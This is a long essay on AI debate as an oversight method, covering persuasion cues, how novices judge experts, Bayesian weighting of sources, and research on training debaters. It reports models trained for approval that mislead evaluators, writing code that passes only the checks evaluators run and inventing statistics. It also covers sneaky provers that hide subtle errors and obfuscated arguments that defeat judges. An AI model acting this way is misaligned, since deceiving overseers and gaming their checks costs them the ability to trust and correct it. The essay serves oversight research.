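People who do not evaluate arguments may still notice how many there are. Wood and colleagues describe this as a rule of thumb that a long message must have a strong case behind it. In their experiment, length swayed only the students who knew least about the topic.

In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo tested whether people treat the number of arguments as a cue. Students read three or nine arguments, strong or weak, for a comprehensive exam that would start either the following year or in ten years. Students who would not have to take the exam agreed more with nine arguments than with three, and the quality of the arguments made little difference. Students who expected to take it responded to quality instead, so adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive to them and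 adding weak ones made it less persuasive.

This helps explain why extra arguments persuaded the involved students but not the others in Chaiken's first experiment. If her arguments were reasonably good, the content of the extra ones may have persuaded those students.

The effect does not always appear. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) also compared three arguments with nine, and found that the number had no significant overall effect. The arguments were of moderate quality, and some students had a real stake in the issue because they could vote on the questions in their final exam. Perhaps the extra arguments weren't good enough to persuade people or bad enough to put them off, but a null result alone cannot establish that.

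Language models can easily produce long text, so experimenters often limit length. A limit of 150 words stops debater A from writing more than debater B, but A can still make nine quick points while B uses the same space to explain one. If the judge counts points, B does worse by concentrating on step 14, even if that is the only step that matters. B could answer all nine points, but would then have less room for the decisive objection.

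In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people read language models' answers to questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Those participants had no opposing debater to point out that the extra sentences added nothing. In a debate both sides can write more, so some of the advantage of length should cancel out. The judge could still become too sure of whichever answer she chooses, just because she has read a lot about it.

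### Confidence and what happens when it is misplaced

The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that people who sound sure are probably right. It makes sense among people who want the same outcome, because those with better information have reason to be surer and no reason to mislead anyone.

Briony Pulford and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested confidence as a cue with pairs of people who had to agree on which face or shape was the target. The partners earned money together, but only one had good information. That person tended to be more confident and more persuasive, so confidence helped the pair find the right answer. This worked about as well by computer as it did face to face, so an AI debater can convey confidence without a voice or a body.

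Debaters lack the shared interest that made the rule work. A gains from sounding sure whether or not step 11 holds, as long as the judge believes it. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) asked people to compare financial advisers who gave probabilities that stocks would rise. People tended to prefer an adviser whose forecasts were too extreme over one whose forecasts were more moderate and better matched to what happened, and they thought the more extreme adviser knew more.

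The preference for confident speakers can reverse when an error is exposed. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people evaluate witnesses who turned out to have made a mistake. The mistake hurt a witness who had been confident about it more than one who had expressed doubt, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible overall. People were apparently judging whether the witnesses knew the limits of their own knowledge.

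B can use this even if the judge cannot follow the main dispute. Suppose A has said without qualification that step 9 covers all keys, and B quotes the line that restricts it to randomly chosen keys. The judge can check this herself, and may then give less weight to A's equally confident claim about step 11. This evidence is imperfect, since a debater who is wrong about step 9 can still be right about the proof.

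In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people learned how they had performed. When this information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident the adviser was, the less people were willing to pay for the information. A judge faces a similar choice when testing a debater's claim takes effort or an extra round of debate.

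The effect of confidence also depends on how a speaker expresses it. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney et al., 2019) examined how people judge overconfident individuals after learning that they performed poorly. Those who had put their confidence into words made a worse impression than cautious people, but those who had shown it only through their manner kept an advantage because they had made no clear claim that could turn out to be false.

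Debaters can convey confidence in text through tone, much as speakers do through posture. If debater A writes that it is 98% sure that a proof holds, debater B can hold A to that number, but B has less to quote if A conveys the same certainty through short, unqualified sentences. Training could therefore favour a confident tone over explicit statements of confidence, especially if judges punish overconfidence when it is exposed.

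*Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026) found that Chinese readers were more likely to reject debunked claims when the sources or numbers were vague. This reaction is useful when a claim is false, but it would also count against B's statement that the bound "appears to fail in some cases", even though that statement may be as certain as the evidence allows. A dishonest debater can avoid the penalty by inventing a precise figure.

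### Whether a model's stated confidence tracks correctness

Confidence would be a helpful cue if debaters expressed it accurately. A speaker is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often she is right, so about 80% of the claims she makes with 80% confidence should be true. Calibration differs from accuracy, because someone who knows little can be perfectly calibrated by admitting it.

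A language model can contain better information about its likely errors than its prose conveys. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. Post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, made the match considerably worse.

Language models may sound confident partly because people prefer confident text. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers asked models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were incorrect. They also found that the human ratings used in training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Training on such ratings can reward a model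 for sounding sure, regardless of whether its answer is right.

Steyvers and colleagues tested a remedy by rewording explanations to reflect the model's internal probability for its answer, using less certain language when that probability was low. People's estimates of the model's accuracy then improved, and they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. So readers can use expressed confidence well when it is informative. But here the experimenters had made it informative, and the model was not rewarded for misleading anyone.

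Debate gives models a different incentive, and early evidence suggests that they are poorly calibrated when debating. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen had ten models argue about policy in 60 three-round debates, and asked each side to estimate its chance of winning. Because only one side can win, the estimates should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% at the start and about 83% by the last round. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance. Models were overconfident even against identical copies of themselves, and their estimates still rose when the researchers had told them the odds were exactly 50%.

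These figures were estimates of the chance of winning a policy debate, not the chance that a factual answer was correct, and models have improved greatly since. Still, the experiment shows that a model's confidence need not fall after it receives an opponent's arguments. A judge who took rising confidence as a sign that a debater had answered the objections would have been misled in many of these debates.

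A debater rewarded only for the judge's verdict loses nothing by claiming certainty unless the judge penalises it. A common scoring rule, by contrast, rewards accurate probabilities. It gives a score of 1 minus the squared difference between the debater's stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the evidence gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.79 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.70. If judges favour confident debaters, training will push both sides towards sounding certain, and confidence will no longer help the judge tell which side is right. A debater that still reports its doubts accurately when its opponent does not will lose some debates in which it is right.

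## When a non-expert is right to rely on cues

Most people who take a doctor's advice over an anonymous blogger's cannot check the medicine themselves. They are usually right to follow this cue. The encryption judge is in a similar position once she has understood as much of step 11 as she can. If she judges only by the arguments, she will be close to guessing. If the debaters' behaviour is evidence of who is right, she should use it, and weigh it by how informative it is and how much she can learn from the arguments.

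### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can be justified in trusting one of two experts who contradict each other. His novice lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to decide. A scientist can assess a colleague partly by comparing the colleague's claims with her own views, but the novice has no views on the subject she would rely on. Goldman was responding to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's trust in experts blind.

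Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Sometimes she doesn't know the vocabulary, and sometimes she understands the statement but has no means of assessing it. Esoteric statements make up much of an expert's case. Even if the novice accepted all of them, she would struggle to say how strongly they support the conclusion, and the opposing expert will often deny that they support it. Other statements are exoteric, which means she can check them. In the encryption debate, she can check whether A quoted step 9 accurately, but not whether the limit in step 11 is tight enough.

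Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, assessments of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best cue a novice has for judging experts. A novice can sometimes check an expert's record even in a field she cannot assess, because a claim that only experts can evaluate now may be one that anyone can check later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A patient can similarly notice that a doctor's treatments keep working. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since the doctor chose each treatment from thousands of medicines. But a juror usually has no chance to look up how often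 an expert witness has been right.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Counting experts is less reliable than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru does alone. More generally, if expert X already believes a hypothesis H, expert Y's agreement is further evidence for H only if

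P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Expert Y's agreement with expert X adds evidence only if Y is at least somewhat less likely to agree when X is wrong. Y could meet this condition by running a separate experiment, or by looking for flaws in X's reasoning and being ready to disagree. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, if debater A says that ten cryptographers accept step 11 of an argument, the judge should want to know whether any of them checked it or they all took the designers' word for it.

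Most of these cues don't help a judge choose between two copies of the same model, because the copies have the same training, record and interest in winning. Further copies would probably share many of their mistakes. The debaters differ mainly in their arguments, which are the evidence the judge finds hardest to assess. Track records are more useful for deciding how far to trust debate itself. A developer can run debates on questions with known answers and count how often the winner was right, although a good record on those questions may not carry over to harder ones.

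### Winning the exchange as evidence

Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes learn from arguments she cannot assess. He distinguishes direct justification, in which she accepts a conclusion because she can see that the premises are true and support it, from indirect justification, in which she draws a conclusion from how well each expert argues.

Suppose B offers a rebuttal each time A defends the encryption proof, while A leaves most of B's objections unanswered. The judge cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but she can see who keeps replying. Goldman calls B's advantage in replying dialectical superiority. He considers it a reasonable though inconclusive sign that B knows more about the question and is therefore more likely to be right.

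This reasoning needs adjusting for AI debate. Goldman's experts presumably believe what they say, so greater expertise makes an expert more likely to be on the right side. When experimenters assign the answers, the debater with the wrong one may know as much as its opponent. It would then fail to reply only because a false answer is hard to defend. So dialectical superiority is good evidence in such a debate only to the extent that Irving and colleagues are right that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

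Goldman says quick, fluent replies may suggest that an expert has already considered the other side's points, but he calls such signs far more tenuous than dialectical superiority. Skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned in 1998 that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems.

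Even counting unanswered objections takes some understanding, because almost any debater can produce something that looks like a reply. If debater A answers an easier objection than the one debater B made, a judge who cannot tell the two objections apart will record that A responded. In *Conflicting Experts and Dialectical Performance* (2005), the philosopher David Matheson asked how laypeople can use dialectical performance to decide between experts. They must recognise whether a reply meets an objection, which is easier for some objections than others. A judge can probably see that the objection "step 9 covers only random keys" has gone unanswered, but not that a reply about the tightness of a bound addresses the wrong quantity.

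Philosophers still disagree about how well novices can judge between experts. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to settle experts' disputes. Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, sets out the stronger sceptical view that people without the relevant scientific background can never justifiably decide between conflicting expert testimonies, and examines recent proposals for how they could. Goldman concluded that novices can sometimes choose between experts with good reason, but that their position is often daunting.

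### Clarity as a signal to stop

A novice also has to decide when she has thought enough. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, suggests that people often go by how clear a subject feels, investigating further if they are confused and moving on if it seems clear. Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. It resembles Chaiken's account, in which people stop once they are confident enough.

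People have some reason to rely on clarity, because they face far more questions than they could settle and need a quick way to decide which ones to leave alone. In later work, Nguyen argues that limited beings cannot avoid shortcuts and trust, and that no way of using them is completely secure.

The danger is that someone can produce the feeling of clarity without the understanding. According to Nguyen, people who understand something feel the facts fall into place, and then feel able to classify and explain new cases easily. A conspiracy theory can provide both feelings by attributing every awkward fact to the same hidden enemy. Its author has an advantage over anyone trying to be accurate, because the author can choose the tidiest story, and it only has to hold up until people stop examining it.

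In the encryption debate, A might compare the proof to a corridor of locked doors and say that step 11 locks the last one. The judge can now explain the proof to a friend. But she still doesn't know how much influence over the key the attacker keeps, and she may no longer feel a need to ask.

Nguyen cites a 2010 analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that ease of processing is a good guide to truth when people mostly encounter true statements. This may be why relying on ease works tolerably well in everyday life. A debate with assigned answers is a less favourable setting, because one of the two answers is always wrong. People can also stop relying on ease, but only if they find out that it has misled them. A builder with a bad theory of bridges will find out when bridges collapse, while the encryption judge may never learn whether her verdict was correct.

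### Combining the source with the content

Logic textbooks often treat an appeal to authority as a fallacy, on the grounds that an argument should be judged on its merits. *Fallacies and heuristics* argues instead that many fallacies are by-products of rules of thumb that people can defend as diagnostic tools. Probability theory gives a more exact account of when the source of a claim should count.

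Bayes' theorem describes how much a piece of evidence e should change someone's belief in a hypothesis h. Her new odds on the hypothesis should be her prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(e | h) / P(e | not h), which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change her belief.

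Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply the theorem to evidence that reaches someone through another person. All she observes is a report, which depends on both the facts and the reliability of the source. The probability of the report if the hypothesis is true is

P(report | h) = P(report | h, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | h, unreliable) × P(unreliable).

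The same calculation for a false hypothesis gives the other term of the likelihood ratio. Content and source therefore combine into one ratio, so someone who fully understands the content should still consider the source if she has to rely on its report of the evidence. In persuasion experiments, by contrast, researchers have mostly used source and content to find out which route people were taking.

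A source that may be unreliable can change a rational person's belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports. Suppose a judge thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and a source is 60% likely to be reliable. If the source is unreliable, it would give the same report half the time, whether or not the claim is true. The source reports evidence that would appear 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. That evidence would raise her belief to 90% if she were certain the source was reliable, but here it raises her belief to only 74%. If the figures for the evidence were 99% and 1%, she would reach 79%, and no evidence from this source could take her above 80%. If an unreliable source would always give the report, the limit falls to about 71%.

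A debater that a judge half trusts therefore gains little by describing more impressive evidence, and does better to give her something she doesn't have to take on trust. Michael and colleagues highlighted genuine quotations, which removed any doubt about whether the words were in the story, although a debater could still choose misleading passages.

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in roughly this way. They had 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues and rate how convinced one speaker should be by the other. In one dialogue, a man says a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty in another version, found no side effects. He had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews". Both the source and the amount of evidence affected the ratings, and having fifty experiments rather than one made more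 difference when the report came from *Science*.

In another experiment, 120 students at Cardiff University rated how strongly they believed a fictitious energy drink would work, before and after reading a message about it. The message came from either a consumer watchdog or the same kind of circular email. The strongest message cited independent tests, a weaker one relied on praise from athletes, and the weakest mostly described the drink's bubbles. The watchdog changed beliefs significantly more than the email only when the message relied on athletes' praise.

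These results fit the Bayesian account but are a weak test of it, because a better source could either increase or reduce the effect of stronger evidence under that account, depending on how convincing the message already is, and the researchers did not calculate in advance how far each message should move people. The printed statistics for the second experiment are also inconsistent. The separate comparisons between sources imply an F statistic of about 6 for the combined effect of source and content, but the reported value is 16.16. The smaller value would still be significant.

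People can also learn about a source from the content of its report. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have used similar models to show how that content should affect a person's view of the source. The students in the 1981 exam experiment did something like this when they rated the author as more qualified after hearing strong arguments.

What a source leaves out can also be evidence. Hahn and colleagues describe a reference letter for a university applicant that says only that he is punctual and polite. If the writer knows him well, the faint praise counts against him, because she would presumably have mentioned his ability if she could. Similarly, if B is a skilled critic with a strong incentive to attack the proof, and its best objection is a misprint in step 3, a debate judge can infer that the proof is more likely to be sound. The judge doesn't need to know cryptography to make this inference,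 but she needs good reason to believe that B would have found a serious flaw and been able to explain it.

### A worked example

This example uses invented probabilities. A judge begins with even odds on two answers and has two signals. Her own reading of the arguments favours the correct answer with probability a, and a cue, such as which debater sounds more confident, favours it with probability c. The signals are independent given the correct answer, so an error in one makes an error in the other no more or less likely.

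Bayes' theorem then gives each signal a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that it is right and ln is the natural logarithm. A signal that is right half the time has a weight of zero. The judge adds the weights when the signals agree and follows the one with the greater weight when they disagree.

| | Judge can mostly follow the arguments | Judge can barely follow them |
|---|---|---|
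| Chance that her reading is right (a) | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Weight of her reading | 1.73 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the cue is right (c) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Weight of the cue | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| What she should follow if they disagree | Her reading | The cue |
| Accuracy of her verdicts | 85% | 65% |

In the first case, the cue never changes the judge's verdict, but it should affect how sure she is. She should be about 91% confident when it agrees with her reading and 75% when it doesn't. In the second case, she should follow the cue even after thinking about the arguments, because relying on her own reading would lower her accuracy from 65% to 55%.

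A judge who weighs all her evidence correctly could still produce the pattern that the elaboration likelihood model predicts, in which cues decide the verdict when the judge has little ability to evaluate the arguments. This is true whether persuasion involves two processes or, as Kruglanski and Thompson argue, only one. So an experiment showing that judges rely more on debaters' confidence as questions get harder would not show that they were judging badly. The experimenters would also need to know how often the more confident debater was right and how well the judges could have done without considering confidence.

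The judge has to know whether she has followed a debate well enough to trust her own reading over the cue. If she follows half her debates and can tell which ones, she will be right 75% of the time. If she can't tell, her best policy is to always trust her reading, which is right in 70% of debates overall and so still beats the cue. A tidy explanation can do harm by convincing her that she has understood a debate she has barely followed. She will then trust a reading that is right 55% of the time over a cue that is right 65% of the time.

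The assumption of independence can also fail. Chaiken and Maheswaran found that a source's reputation could influence what motivated readers thought of ambiguous arguments. If A's confident tone leads the judge to read step 11 favourably, her reading resembles the opinion of one of the guru's followers, and she learns little from its agreement with the cue. In the extreme case, where her reading simply repeats the cue but she treats it as an independent signal that is right 85% of the time, she would feel 91% sure of verdicts that are right only 65% of the time.

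Whether a judge gains by switching to the cue also depends on c, the probability that the cue favors the right answer. If c falls to 0.50, following the cue is no better than tossing a coin, and she would do slightly better with her own poor reading. At 0.40, she would do better tossing a coin than following the cue. She may not notice that c has changed, because the confident debater sounds the same as before. The cue stays informative only while debaters with the right answer display it more often than debaters with the wrong one, and in AI debate the debaters control what they display.

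## What stronger debaters do to the judge's evidence

In the worked example, the encryption judge's own reading of the arguments pointed to the right answer 55% of the time and the cue pointed to it 65% of the time, so she did best to follow the cue. Both figures can fall, independently of each other, as debaters grow more capable. Harder arguments can make her reading less accurate, and training debaters on judges' verdicts can make the cue less accurate.

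### Two ways to lose accuracy

A judge evaluates arguments less well when they become too complex for her to follow. Debaters who can keep track of forty quantities will make arguments that depend on all forty, even if they were never rewarded for persuasion. But stronger debaters may also explain things better and find more flaws. Elasky and colleagues cite evidence of both effects. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared four games in which one system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in playing strength, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system got stronger.

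Confidence becomes a worse cue because a debater that loses when it hedges learns to stop hedging. One debater may still sound slightly surer than the other, but it is no more likely to be right. The table shows how the judge's accuracy changes if her own reading is still right 55% of the time.

| How often the cue favours the right answer (c) | Accuracy if she follows the cue | Accuracy if she follows her reading | Best she could do if she knew c |
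|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 65% | 55% | 65%, by following the cue |
| 0.50 | 50% | 55% | 55%, by following her reading |
| 0.40 | 40% | 55% | 60%, by choosing against the cue |

A judge who formed her habits when c was 0.65 gives the cue about three times the weight of her own reading, so she follows the cue whenever they disagree. If c has fallen to 0.40, she is still 69% confident when her reading and the cue agree, but she is right in only 45% of those cases.

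Even if the judge somehow knew that c was 0.40, choosing against the cue would not work for long, because debaters trained on her new verdicts would learn to sound hesitant.

### Why shared cues cancel

A judge choosing between two debaters can only be swayed by a difference between them. If both sound completely certain, or both sound unsure, their confidence favours neither. So debates need not become less accurate merely because models write more fluently every year. But the judge does lose any information the cue used to provide, which in the example lowers her accuracy from 65% back to 55%. It falls further only if she keeps relying on small, now meaningless differences in tone, or if the wrong side becomes better at producing the cue.

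Debate has an advantage over consultancy, which has only one speaker, because an opponent can offset a speaker's confidence. This advantage depends on the debaters being about equally strong. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and they suggest having the same model play both sides.

That makes the debaters equally skilled but does not give them equally good material. The debater with the wrong answer can choose the tidiest story, while an honest opponent may have to hedge. If judges dislike hedging, c can fall below 0.50 between two copies of the same model. Other cues favour the honest side. When the debate software verifies quotations, the debater with the right answer will usually have more to quote, but a confident tone is equally easy to produce for either answer.

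Cues can make a judge less accurate even when they cancel out. If both debaters fill their arguments with jargon, neither gains an advantage, but the judge understands less of what either has written, and the accuracy of her own reading may fall from 55% towards 50%.

### Training against evaluators who miss mistakes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training models for approval affects human evaluators. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The rewards stood in for human approval. On the question task, they came from either a model of how people had judged similar arguments or a model of which chatbot replies users generally preferred. On the programming task, the model was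 rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

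| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. In the worst case, they were wrong on 58.5% of questions with two options, which is worse than chance and close to the bottom row of the earlier table. They put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

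Some of what the models learned made their output harder for evaluators to read. The trained model's incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer of the small, separate functions that help a reader find a mistake. One passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was easy to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it often failed the first test an evaluator tried. Other changes gave evaluators more convincing cues that a wrong answer was right. The trained model defended one answer consistently, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

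When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that rewarding stand-ins for approval had caused the problem. The models were small and are now long out of date, and no opponent pointed out their errors. But in 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues again saw approval rise while accuracy fell, this time with a weaker model as the evaluator.

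Training for correctness can make a judge's task harder too. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at checking them. This happened even though the model was never rewarded for persuading anyone.

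As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions. They then rewarded the larger model in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They repeated this over several rounds, each time training a new verifier on the latest attempts to fool the previous one.

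The helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to check, although they were less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. The same training made the sneaky solutions harder for people to catch, replacing obvious mistakes with a single subtle one, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. However, the human data on sneaky solutions come from a pilot study with design flaws. The method also needs an answer key, which developers lack for the questions debate is meant for.

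Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the larger model's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. It also failed when the two models were the same size, perhaps because the sneaky model could then predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that different settings would have made training work in either case. The models were also much weaker, and the problems much easier, than those for which a developer would need debate today.

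More training does not always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. A small model trained on examples of persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model without that training. A further stage, which trained it to favor arguments that had persuaded people over ones that hadn't, had no detectable additional effect (0.03). However, that stage used a fixed set of old arguments, so the model got no feedback on its own arguments, whereas a debater would get feedback after every verdict.

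Dalmiere and colleagues also describe a study of 76,977 people and 19 models, in which additional training and prompting could increase persuasiveness far more than model size could. If that holds for debate, a developer cannot assume that a debater only slightly more capable than the judge is harmless, because what it has learned about winning may matter more than the capability gap.

### Facts as cues

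A debater can also persuade by filling an argument with specific claims. One of Wen and colleagues' questions was about open-access publishing, which makes research free to read. The trained model defended the wrong answer with invented statistics about what open access would add to national economies. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

Figures like these are evidence to a reader who can check them, but a reader who can't check them learns only that the debater has produced a lot of figures. For her, the density of factual claims works as a cue, much as the number of arguments did for Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students. She may not notice that she is responding to a cue rather than to evidence, because she has paid attention to the content and could list the facts that convinced her.

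An opponent can help the judge by showing that a figure is false. But A can invent a statistic in one sentence, and B may need five to refute it. Under a word limit, B will have to leave some of A's figures unanswered, and the judge may take B's silence as agreement.

### Narrowing the dispute

Irving and colleagues answer much of this. B can pick out one of A's claims and attack it, so the judge doesn't have to evaluate everything A has written. A has to defend that claim, B attacks part of the defence, and the dispute narrows until it reaches something the judge can check.

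In one example, two debaters argue over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. After more exchanges, they agree that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. They disagree only about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that it must be unique if those three points are true. The debater who attacked the lemma also can't switch to an earlier one, having already said that this was the first mistake.

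Two debaters can narrow a dispute over a million-step calculation to a single step in about 20 rounds. The judge asks A for the result at the halfway point. B says which half contains the mistake, A gives the result halfway through that half, and so on. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute.

Irving and colleagues also proved a general result about debates judged by a fast computer program instead of a human. A program that checks one debater's answer can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If the program judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which is believed to be much larger. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a program that saw six random pixels identified 59.4% of the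 images correctly. When two debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, though neither could lie about what a pixel showed.

If narrowing a dispute to one deciding claim works, a wider capability gap could even help the judge. She might have a 55% chance of judging the whole encryption dispute correctly but a 95% chance of judging its final step correctly, and stronger debaters should be better at finding that step. Confidence and fluency would matter less because she would again be using the central route to judge the claim that decides the debate.

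Irving and colleagues were not sure whether people are good at checking logical statements full of words they don't understand, or whether someone who can keep only three statements in mind could follow a debate a hundred statements long. Their proof also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find any mistake in the other's argument.

### When nobody can find the mistake

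In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe a problem that arises when debaters have limited abilities. They studied debates between people about physics questions, with human judges. Barnes and Christiano had found ways to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or changing what they meant. But a dishonest debater could still make an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that both debaters know must contain an error, although neither can say where.

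Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these reasons is false, but can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range in two and the same problem arises again.

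The halving procedure now works against the honest debater. If an argument has a million steps and one mistake, an honest debater who has to guess which half contains the mistake will guess right all 20 times in about one debate in a million. In the rest, the judge ends at a sound step, and the dishonest debater appears to be right.

A judge can't distrust every argument in which nobody can find a mistake, because that describes good arguments too. The honest debater might prove that RSA-2048 is not prime by proving that a certain test is reliable. Its opponent could reply that there must be an error somewhere in that proof. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who says it contains a mistake but can't find it. Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, since the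 honest side could explain why errors in its own proof would be easier to find. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. Honest physics arguments were also long, with around 30 claims before they were half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim for the honest side to win.

In the encryption debate, suppose B has good reason to believe that the method is insecure but can't tell which of the proof's 4,000 steps fails. A says that every step follows and defends any step B picks, while B says that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge learns almost nothing from reading these arguments. B is honest but sounds evasive, so a judge who falls back on confidence will choose A. An obfuscated argument can therefore prevent the judge from assessing the arguments themselves and also make confidence a misleading cue.

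It is unclear how often this would happen. Barnes and Christiano's general recipe for such arguments is to keep adding claims that sound relevant and would be true about half the time if the answer were wrong. In 2025, Barnes said it was plausible that the recipe would not work for every claim. Its value was also harder to see in ordinary free-form debates, because the dishonest side had so many other tricks.

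### Letting the honest side say how unsure it is

One solution is to have debaters write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), the honest side can then always win with a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But writing out the full argument gives up much of the benefit of narrowing the debate.

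*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the narrowing but changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can decide. If the prover was right about the direction of the error, it earns a reward that grows with the size of the error.

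Suppose the prover hides one false claim among ten and doesn't know which it is. The estimator can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true. The claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, or by about one if the prover hides the mistake in the same way again. The prover therefore earns very little. The estimator wins by accurately estimating the chance of a mistake without saying where it is, which would sound like a weak reply in an ordinary debate.

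An honest prover can still beat an estimator that gives unfairly low probabilities. Eventually, either the estimator gives an accurate probability or the judge decides the final claim, and this reveals the inconsistency. Because rewards grow each round, the prover then gains more than it lost earlier.

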